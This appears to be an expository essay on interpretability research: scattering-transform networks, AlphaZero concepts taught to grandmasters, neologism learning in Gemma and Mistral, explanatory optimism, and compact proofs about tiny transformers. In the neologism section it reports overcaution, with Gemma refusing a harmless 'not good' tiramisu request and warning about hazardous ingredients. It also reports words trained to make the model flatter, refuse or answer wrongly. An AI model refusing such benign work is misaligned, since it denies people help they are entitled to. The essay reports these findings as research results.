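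The everyday words "edge" and "curve" describe little of what a whole layer of edge or curve detectors does. An engineer would recognise many of these layers as filter banks, which are sets of filters that each respond to a different frequency band or orientation. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels underneath by its weights and adds up the results, an operation called convolution.

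The filters in a classic bank are wavelets, which are short bursts of a wave. A wavelet responds to one small region at a time, so unlike the Fourier transform it can show where a brief event happened. Its weights add up to zero, so it ignores uniform brightness. Rotating and stretching a single wavelet produces the whole bank.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, use such a bank to compute the scattering transform, which the mathematician Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012. It describes a texture in three steps: convolve, take the modulus, average. (The modulus of a number is its size without its sign.)

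A single row of pixels shows why each step is there. If a filter subtracts each pixel from the next, the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1, ... give 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., which average to zero. Plain grey also gives zero, so averaging at this point could not distinguish stripes from grey. After the modulus, the stripes give 1, 1, 1, 1, ..., which average to 1, while grey still gives zero. Moving the stripes by one pixel swaps the signs of the filter's outputs, but the average after the modulus remains 1. The final number therefore records that the row has stripes of this width, but not where they start. The actual transform uses complex-valued wavelets, and there too the modulus removes the exact position of the wave.

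Averaging loses information as well. Strong stripes on half of a row and stripes half as strong on the whole row have the same average modulus, 0.5. To separate them, the transform applies a second, wider wavelet to the moduli before it averages, and this wavelet responds to the change from striped to plain. With x for the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the two wavelets, φ for the averaging filter and ∗ for convolution, the two kinds of measurement are

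|x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ  and  ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

A bank with several orientations and widths produces a long list of these averages. To check informally what the list captures, Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the averages matched those of a real texture. The resulting images looked like the original material.

This algorithm also comes with a theory. Mallat proved that, for suitable wavelets, the transform never increases the distance between two images, so a small change in the pixels cannot cause a large change in the description. For the averages to be informative, the theory requires that the image's statistics be the same everywhere, as they roughly are for gravel or cloth, and that the image be large enough to estimate them. A photograph of a kitchen doesn't meet this condition, and averaging over the whole picture would lose most of what matters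 in it.

### Generic and specific interpretability

Researchers often call a network interpretable because its architecture follows the steps of a known algorithm, with one layer for each step. Zhang and colleagues call this generic algorithmic interpretability. Its weakness is that the description holds for any weights, even random ones. Specific algorithmic interpretability means that the particular weights of a trained network implement a particular algorithm, which could turn out to be false. For example, saying that a convolutional layer applies a set of filters is a generic claim, while saying that 25 particular weights form a wavelet at 45 degrees is a specific one.

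Training tends to destroy specific interpretability, because it can move the weights anywhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore started with a convolutional network whose weights they had set by hand to compute the scattering transform exactly, and put a linear classifier on top. They trained the classifier first and then the whole network, with a penalty that grew as the weights moved away from their starting values. The parameter λ set the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 meant no penalty.

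They also had a statistical reason to limit the distance. They proved a bound on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The main part of the bound grows as R/√M, where R is the distance and M is the number of training images, so halving the distance lowers the bound about as much as collecting four times as many images.

They compared their network with three others. One had the same architecture but random starting weights. Another kept the scattering transform fixed and learned only the classifier. The third, ScatNet B.A., also kept the wavelets fixed but learned how to combine their outputs. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, first with the smallest training set and then with the full one. DTD and SuroTex contain textures, EuroSAT contains satellite images, and MINC-2500 contains materials in ordinary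 scenes.

| Dataset and training set | Random start | Fixed scattering | Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | ScatNet B.A. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 6 images per class | 11.1 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, full | 34.1 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 8–9 per class | 45.4 | 27.8 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, full | 92.0 | 87.1 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| MINC-2500, 4 per class | 11.9 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
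| MINC-2500, full | 55.4 | 40.6 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex, 1 per class | 49.0 | 34.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, full | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

With very few images, the fine-tuned network did best on all four datasets, though its lead over ScatNet B.A. on MINC-2500 was smaller than the variation between runs. With the full training sets, it did best on DTD and EuroSAT but was slightly behind on SuroTex and 12 points behind on MINC-2500. The theory of the algorithm would have predicted roughly this. MINC-2500 has the least texture-like images of the four, and the fixed transform was 29 points behind the best network there, compared with 5 points on SuroTex.

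The fine-tuned network's accuracy doesn't show whether it still implements the scattering transform. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each filter's weights still added up to nearly zero, as a wavelet's must, and measured how far each filter was from the closest ideal wavelet. Filters trained from random starting weights typically failed the first check. The fine-tuned filters stayed much closer to wavelets, although the worst of them drifted as the training set grew. Their orientations, frequencies and widths hardly changed with λ = 1, but shifted substantially with no penalty on every dataset except EuroSAT.

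The most accurate version of their network, though, was usually the one with no penalty, whose filters had moved furthest from the algorithm. With the full training sets, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 7.2 percentage points, and most on MINC-2500. In these experiments, keeping a specific interpretation reduced accuracy only slightly for images that suited the algorithm, but by a fair amount for images that did not.

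Fine-tuning also allowed the network to mix the outputs of different filters, which the scattering transform never does, so the network could in principle keep every wavelet, and pass the checks on its filters, while computing something else. Interchange interventions would test this better. Zhang and colleagues knew the algorithm because they had built it into the network. Their results are good evidence that a network with a known algorithm can perform well, but they don't show that a network trained in the usual way contains an algorithm that anyone would recognise.

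### Does knowing how answer the question why?

Suppose the texture network mistakes a photograph of cloth for bark, and its owner asks why. A list of convolutions, moduli and averages describes how the network reached "bark", but the owner might fairly complain that it doesn't answer the question.

Defenders reply that the list can explain more than the complaint suggests. Rabiza cites a slogan from philosophers who study mechanisms, "explaining why by explaining how". Geiger and colleagues, in the paper with the equality test, similarly hold that explaining why something happened means finding what made a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. By this standard, the owner can have a good answer. The classifier on top is linear, so a researcher can see which averages counted most towards "bark", change them and check whether the answer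 becomes "cloth".

The owner might instead be asking why the method works, which the theory of the algorithm explains. But she might also want to know why training produced this method and not another, and the algorithm doesn't explain that. Varma and colleagues try to explain it by how efficient different circuits are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation isn't ontic, because it rests on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. If so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria exclude an explanation that people could reasonably want, which is a good reason to read "mechanistic" as the name of one type of explanation and not as a mark of quality.

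The reply also does little for the hospital patient, who still needs to be told which of the algorithm's variables, if any, represents race. Rabiza observes that mechanistic explanations usually stop at components that people in a field find unproblematic. An engineer can accept an explanation that stops at a wavelet, but the patient can't, because she asked about a person rather than a signal.

### Algorithms that nobody has named

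In all the examples so far, researchers could recognise the algorithm, such as a Fourier transform or a filter bank, because mathematicians happened to have described it already. But people have described only a finite number of algorithms, and a network may learn one that isn't among them.

Causal abstraction does not strictly require the algorithm to have a name. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave open what counts as an algorithm, and H can be any set of variables and rules. Researchers could therefore show by intervention that a network follows steps nobody had seen before. But without a theory of those steps, they would not know in advance why the steps gave correct answers or when they would fail, and that knowledge was the main argument for accepting the algorithm as a sufficient explanation.

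Researchers might also never find the algorithm's steps. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, has a parable about an ancient computer from an alien civilisation that developed its mathematics, logic and computing entirely separately from ours. The speaker doubts that people could work out what the machine does by experimenting on it. It might be better to think hard about what problems the machine was solving and use that to look for the right abstractions. For AI, this would mean studying how our own thinking works.

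Dmitry Vaintrob agrees with about half of this, but argues in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* that people have already done what the parable makes look hard. He compares the alien computer to physics, where hardly anything matched what people had expected of waves, particles, space or time. They worked it out mainly by ordinary science, adjusting old models whenever the data didn't fit. His main example is quantum mechanics. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists put together rules about which orbits an electron could occupy. The rules more or less worked, though everyone admitted they made no sense. Heisenberg then treated a table of numbers from this theory as a matrix and arrived at a single explanation for many of the separate results.

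Vaintrob concludes from this history that rough, partly wrong ideas can still be worth building on, and that the order of discovery matters less than one might think, since physicists have often reached the same theory by different routes. If the same is true of neural networks, researchers don't need the right abstraction before they start.

Commenters on the post questioned whether neural networks are similar to physics. One argued that physics is unusually easy because data is almost unlimited and theories are easy to check. Someone correctly replied that researchers have even more data on neural networks and can check theories about them even more easily, but conceded that networks are messier and yield less to elegant mathematics. Another commenter thought that physics is tractable because understanding its parts helps explain the whole. In biology it often does not, and scientists who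 understand single neurons well still do not understand groups of them. On the evidence so far, this is the more serious difficulty, since the clearest successes involve single layers and very small networks.

A third comment was that physicists have had centuries to work out a single set of laws that stayed the same, whereas companies replace their AI models every few months. Vaintrob's answer is therefore much more encouraging if different networks tend to learn the same algorithms than if each new model requires a breakthrough like Heisenberg's.

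His example also makes the view more demanding than it first appeared. Physicists had to form concepts they did not have in 1900 to develop quantum mechanics, and then teach those concepts to other people. Researchers who found an equally strange algorithm in a network would have to do the same.

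## The view that people should learn the machine's concepts

Some researchers think people should try to learn new concepts from networks, without waiting for old ideas to fail as they did in physics. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. For instance, a language model's concept of high-quality code may overlap with a programmer's without matching it. If so, explaining a network is partly a communication problem, because people and machines lack words for each other's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining neologisms, which they define as new words for machine concepts that people want to learn or human concepts that people want to teach a machine.

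Their best example is the "sentiment neuron". Researchers at OpenAI gave this name in 2017 to a neuron whose activation tracked fairly well whether a sentence was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think the label encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits what one already believes, though they don't consider it a bad label. A researcher who reads "sentiment" expects a high activation on a glowing review, and once she sees one she has little reason to look further. The label "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind her that what the neuron tracks probably differs from the human concept of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

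*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) makes the related argument that people and machines can communicate through named concepts only if each name has nearly the same meaning for both. Anyone who uses an existing word for a machine's concept assumes that it does. A new word, such as "sentiment-M", is only a reminder that the meanings may differ. Somebody still has to find out where sentiment-M differs from sentiment, and the tests that catch wrong feature labels work equally well whatever the label is.

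Hewitt and colleagues also think that words settle at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be used, while "thing" applies so widely that it conveys very little. They compare the first to a full trace of a network's arithmetic, and the second to broad statements such as that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position. Words like "doomscroll" survive because they are general enough to reuse and specific enough to inform. This describes long-used words well, but a word that a researcher has just attached to a vector hasn't been through that selection.

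A new word also has to name a concept its audience can learn. Hewitt and colleagues use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. This is why they think world-class players were the right people to learn chess concepts from a machine.

### Are new words necessary?

Language models have come to share more human concepts as companies have trained larger models on more data, and this trend might continue until the gap between human and machine concepts closes by itself. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples, in which a change that means nothing to a person drastically alters a model's output, will probably persist. They add that superhuman models will widen the gap, because these models will do things that people, by definition, don't know how to do.

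The second part of this reply draws its conclusion too quickly, because a machine can beat every human player without having any new concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the AlphaZero study, lists three possible sources of superhuman performance: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Early chess engines relied on human knowledge and became superhuman by examining far more positions than a person could.

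Others think existing words are enough because a long description can express whatever a short word can. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but say life would be awkward without the word "house", which also forms part of "houseboat" and "courthouse". They are right about the convenience, but the concession undermines the title of their paper. If a few paragraphs of ordinary English can convey a concept, people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly. A stronger reply would be that people can learn some concepts only from examples or practice, as they learn to recognise a face.

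Hewitt and colleagues argue against seeking a complete map of a network's circuits. They say that mapping doesn't scale to large models, and that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand it. The worm is a poor comparison, because its wiring diagram doesn't record how strongly one neuron affects another, while researchers have every weight of an artificial network. Lillicrap and Kording's point about Go is a better argument, because a complete map of a network for a broad task would probably be too long for anyone to understand.

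Hewitt and colleagues also argue against the ideal of an exact mechanistic account with as little abstraction as possible. They ask where such an account should stop, since it could go from layers to single neurons, then to the chip and finally to its atoms. But people who look for algorithms can agree with this, because causal abstraction is itself a theory of which details an explanation can leave out. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that researchers pick out components for their role in the computation and nothing guarantees that a person could learn them, and this objection does apply to the algorithm view.

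### How human are a chess network's concepts?

Chess is a good test of the premise that machines have different concepts from ours, because players have been naming theirs for centuries. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that probes could accurately detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for playing like a human. Some concepts may be useful to any strong player, human or machine.

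Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 to detect whether a position shows each of six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, their best probes were right about 80 to 85 percent of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, not much better than guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

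The fall in accuracy doesn't establish that anything alien has replaced the human concepts. Activations in layer 2 are still close to the raw board, from which anyone could estimate control of the centre, so high accuracy there doesn't show that the network uses human concepts. By layer 15 the network has nearly finished selecting a move. It might have used knight outposts in layer 8 and then discarded that information because later layers needed only the result. Researchers would need to intervene in the middle layers to find out.

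The probes may also be at fault. The most flexible of the three types, which reads a whole layer at once, scored only 57 to 67 percent on ordinary chess, while the simplest vectors scored 77 to 86 percent. A flexible probe should do at least as well as a simple one when it has enough examples, so a shortage of labelled positions probably lowered some of the scores.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions for all six concepts, by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of "10-20%". Lomasov and colleagues think the network has memorised patterns and doesn't understand the principles. They may be right, since the network also plays much worse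 in Chess960, but the probes could equally have learned something specific to ordinary positions.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that nobody had labelled, which probes can't find, so they let AlphaZero's own preferences supply the examples. When AlphaZero considers a move, it searches through possible continuations and ends up with a line of play it prefers and others it rates as worse. If it prefers a line because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present in the activations along the line. (It should be less present if the plan is to prevent something.) For each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a vector v that solves this problem:

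minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations in one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a worse line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero, so that v leaves out irrelevant detail.

In a layer with three neurons, for example, the preferred line might give activations of (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), while the worse line gives (2, 1, 1) and then (4, 2, 1). The vector (0, 1, 0) works because it scores the preferred line higher at both steps, by 5 to 1 and 6 to 2. The vector (1, 0, 0) fails because at the second step it scores the preferred line 3 and the worse line 4. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so a solver has to require some minimum difference. The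 real layers have up to 16,384 neurons, and each vector has to separate the preferred line from several worse ones that branch off at different points.

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and positions from grandmasters' games covered 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The differences are only a few percent, but AlphaZero's positions were no more varied as inputs, so the network seems to represent something in its own games that is missing from human ones. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they started from positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

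This produced many vectors, including some for familiar ideas and some that fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others, and compared it with a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
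- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of main directions in human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 percent.

Out of every thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

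The filters measure something slightly different from what their names suggest. The student is an earlier version of the teacher with the same architecture, so a concept it learns easily might still be very hard for a person. A concept counts as novel if human games lack it, but players may know it and avoid it because it is too risky against a real opponent.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

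The journal version gives the number of puzzles on which each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The percentages are from the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |

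(The last row doesn't quite agree, because 7 of 15 is 47 percent. A score of 44 percent would be 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. But each saw 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases, including repeats, so each score in the table depends on only 12 to 16 puzzles. If teaching had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would still rise one time in sixteen.

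Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and scores in whole puzzles, it can't be below about 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, which is still decent but not overwhelming evidence of improvement.

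The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because there was no control group. The grandmasters may have got used to the type of puzzle, or the second set may have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues also mention that the teaching may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. In the machine experiment, they dealt with the same problem by training a second student on random positions. The equivalent here would be a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then took the same test.

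Even the machine comparison leaves some doubt about what the student learned. Students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Their gains may therefore have come partly from better general training material, and not only from learning the concept.

Another difficulty is that a puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreeing with it is usually a good sign. But some positions have more than one good move, and a player can find the right move for the wrong reason.

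In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work when it would otherwise lose. A player who copied the move to g5 without understanding the reason for it would score the point for the puzzle but probably make a mistake later.

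In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, and called the pawn push "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. By their definition, the grandmaster may still have learned a concept, since he or she got better at the task. But nobody could write down what the grandmaster had learned, so it wouldn't help someone who needed a written explanation.

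Hewitt and colleagues cite this study as showing that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable". (In the stricter sense of the word, nobody could learn an alien concept.) Schut and colleagues more fairly call their result a proof of concept. Their study makes it plausible that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, and others could repeat the method with more players and a control group.

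### Teaching new words to a language model

Unlike Schut and colleagues, who used no words, Hewitt's group has tried to create new ones, called neologisms. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. To create a neologism, researchers add one new embedding and freeze every other weight in the model. They then write prompts such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and pair each with one response that has the property they want and one that doesn't. Training adjusts the new embedding until the model is more likely to produce the first kind of response. The model behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the word.

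In the position paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used this method to learn about a machine's concept of a good answer. They had the language model Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, and trained a new word on the best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma's lowest-scoring answers were often refusals. This tells people something about Gemma, though they could also have learned it by reading the low-scoring answers.

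Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (October 2025). They trained new words for seven properties in a small version of Gemma and then asked the model what each word meant. Gemma had seen only examples, not definitions, but could often describe the meaning sensibly. One word was trained on incorrect answers, and Gemma compared the answers that word produced to "a digital shrug".

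A model might invent such a description, so Hewitt and colleagues tested it by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. The scores below show how far each version moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0 percent) to that of the training examples (100 percent). Gemini, a stronger model, wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a list of questions. The synonyms are single words that Gemma gave.

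| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words for every property except the frequent use of "like". This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to explain themselves, but it also suggests that ordinary English was enough for most of these properties.

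A description can score highly without being accurate. The description for wrong answers tells the model, among other things, to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Anyone who followed that instruction would give wrong answers, but not the same ones. The test compares only behaviour, so it can establish behavioural faithfulness at most.

In an early trial, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word it had been trained on for one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same phrase reduced Gemini's median reply from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that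 has the same effect on a model.

"Lack" must have been able to shorten Gemma's replies before the neologism was trained, because Gemma's existing weights were frozen during training. The neologism only led researchers to the effect. Not every odd word has it, since asking for "a record answer" didn't shorten Gemma's replies at all. But nobody seems to have asked people how they would answer a request for "a lack answer". Some would probably guess that something should be missing, and reply briefly.

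Single words like these are easy to learn once someone has pointed them out. The word "likely" was a harder case, and the closest thing in the study to a machine-only concept. A response counts as likely if Gemini gives it a clearly higher probability than a reference response, which no person could judge by reading. With the new word in the prompt, 67 percent of responses met this test, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. Combining "likely" with words for short answers and answers with many numbers was harder, but the new words still did better overall than examples. So a model can learn a word for a property that people can't see, and people can use the word to ask for that property, but no person in the study learned what makes a response likely.

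Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, and compared new words with plain instructions. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8 percent. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2 percent and the instruction closed 85.7 percent. When they used both new words together, the answers were still fairly short but closed only 23.4 percent of the gap for suitability to children. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations, especially after training on a wider range of prompts, so the weak combined result may be due to the training.

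These comparisons support the view that existing words are enough, but only for human concepts that already have words, such as "short" and "suitable for children". A fairer test would take a concept from a superhuman model, give one group of people a long description of it and another group a new word with examples, and compare how well each group predicts the model's behaviour.

Mistral also made up words. When Park and colleagues asked it to describe answers for children, it occasionally produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", and it explained the second as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, which the model had seen only in questions and not in answers. If so, the made-up words are not names for the model's own concepts.

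### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

How much people could learn in this way depends on whether important alien concepts exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful answer the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that humans can understand "everything important for the behaviour" of any intelligence "with implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The weak version holds only that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such an intelligence.

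"Implicit explanatory knowledge" is the idea that a network's internal steps already contain an explanation of its answers, which researchers can extract. Something is "human-understandable" if people can understand it given as much time as they need, good explanations, external memory and other tools. The remaining term, "explanatory complexity class", would group intelligences by how complex their explanations are, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave its definition to future work. They acknowledge that they give no arguments for the principle. They present it as something that mechanistic interpretability needs, because researchers can't explain networks to people if most of what matters in them is beyond human understanding.

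The missing definition is a serious problem because nothing could refute the strong principle without an independent way to tell which class a machine is in. If somebody found a concept that no person could learn, a defender could always say that the machine belonged to a higher class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the physicist David Deutsch, compare the principle to a fact about computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise understand any other. The comparison is suggestive, but the principle still needs a separate argument, because a person could simulate AlphaZero by hand without understanding why it moved the bishop to g5.

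A formal proof would be the strongest support for the weak principle, but experiments could also help. Researchers could use interventions to find the concepts that matter most to a superhuman model's behaviour. They could then try to teach people a representative sample of these concepts, including ones that seemed unteachable, and measure how much of the model's behaviour those people could predict in new cases. If they could predict most of it, in several fields and better than a control group, the weak principle would start to look likely. The AlphaZero study can't show how much of a model's behaviour people could learn to predict, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed a filter for teachability. It supports the more modest claim that people can learn some machine-only concepts.

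A single important concept that nobody could learn would refute the strong principle, if the machine were clearly of the kind the principle covers. Failed attempts to teach a concept would be only weak evidence that nobody could learn it. Stronger evidence would be a proof that any rule for predicting when the model applies the concept must be extremely long, with millions of separate exceptions and no pattern to them. Refuting the weak principle would require showing this for most of a model's important behaviour.

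If Lillicrap and Kording are right, a large network as a whole may be like this, even though a person could understand any single fact stored in it. Such a network would count against the principle if people have to understand all of it at once, but not if they only have to understand whichever part they ask about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's wording allows either reading.

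## The view that an explanation need not be understandable to people

If much of what matters in a large network is too complicated for any person to follow, better labels and teaching won't explain it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, think such a network could still have a good explanation. ARC's 2025 progress report, *Competing with sampling*, describes explanations, written in a formal language, that might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Nobody would read them; an algorithm would use them to answer questions about the network, such as how often it will do something catastrophic.

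People mostly want explanations for what they can do with them. An engineer wants to know whether a network will keep working in new conditions, and a regulator wants a guarantee that it won't do certain things. If a machine can derive the right answers from an explanation, the limits of human memory seem irrelevant to whether the explanation is good. When the explanation is a formal proof, a short program can check it even if it runs to millions of lines, and anyone who trusts that program can rely on the conclusion without having followed the proof.

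### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote proofs about very small transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting weights, which on average gave the right answer for 99.92 percent of sequences.

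Each proof shows that a network's accuracy over all sequences is at least some number b. It consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy can't be lower than the program's result, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and people write it only once, so nearly all of the proof's length comes from the record of the program's run. Gross and colleagues therefore measured length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

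The simplest proof, brute force, is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations, and making the sequences one number longer would multiply how many there are by 64.

Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by first working out how the networks do the task. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each item in a sequence a weight, then takes a weighted average of information from the items. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network then copies whatever has the most weight. The 50 gets nearly all the weight in the sequence 5, 50, 20, 30 but only about 53 percent in 50, 49, 49, 49, which makes the second sequence harder.

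Because attention takes a weighted average, the network must be right about a mixed sequence if it is right about all the simpler sequences that are mixed. If it is right about sequences such as 5, 50, 5, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30, it must also be right about 5, 50, 20, 30. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose those three numbers. The order of the sequence hardly affects these networks, so the program assumes the worst order.

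Even shorter proofs account for only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for everything else. The table shows the average over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging trick | 2²¹, or 2 million | 34.9% |

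The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. To see how, suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's score when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0.

The averaging trick partly fixes this problem. If the second part depends almost entirely on the largest number, the program can calculate the second part's average contribution for each largest number and add it to the first part before looking for the worst case, which recovers the 10. To use the trick, somebody has to know that the second part behaves this way. In the real networks, using this kind of knowledge doubled the bound with about the same amount of computation.

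More accurate descriptions also gave better bounds. Some of the short proofs replace a large table of attention scores with a single pattern, roughly "larger numbers get more attention". The closer a network's table was to that pattern, the higher the accuracy these proofs could guarantee. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation without relying on anyone's sense of whether it is illuminating. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method for this reason, and researchers have applied it to networks that learn group operations, whose published explanations conflict.

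These proofs are weaker evidence that an explanation need not be understandable to people. Gross and colleagues first understood the mechanism and then used that understanding to write the proofs, and they report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

The method also works poorly when the explanation leaves things out. Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, and each simplification introduced only a small error. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, so its bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors don't build up. *Evaluating Explanations* lists finding useful bounds for much larger models as an open problem.

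### Estimates that presume independence

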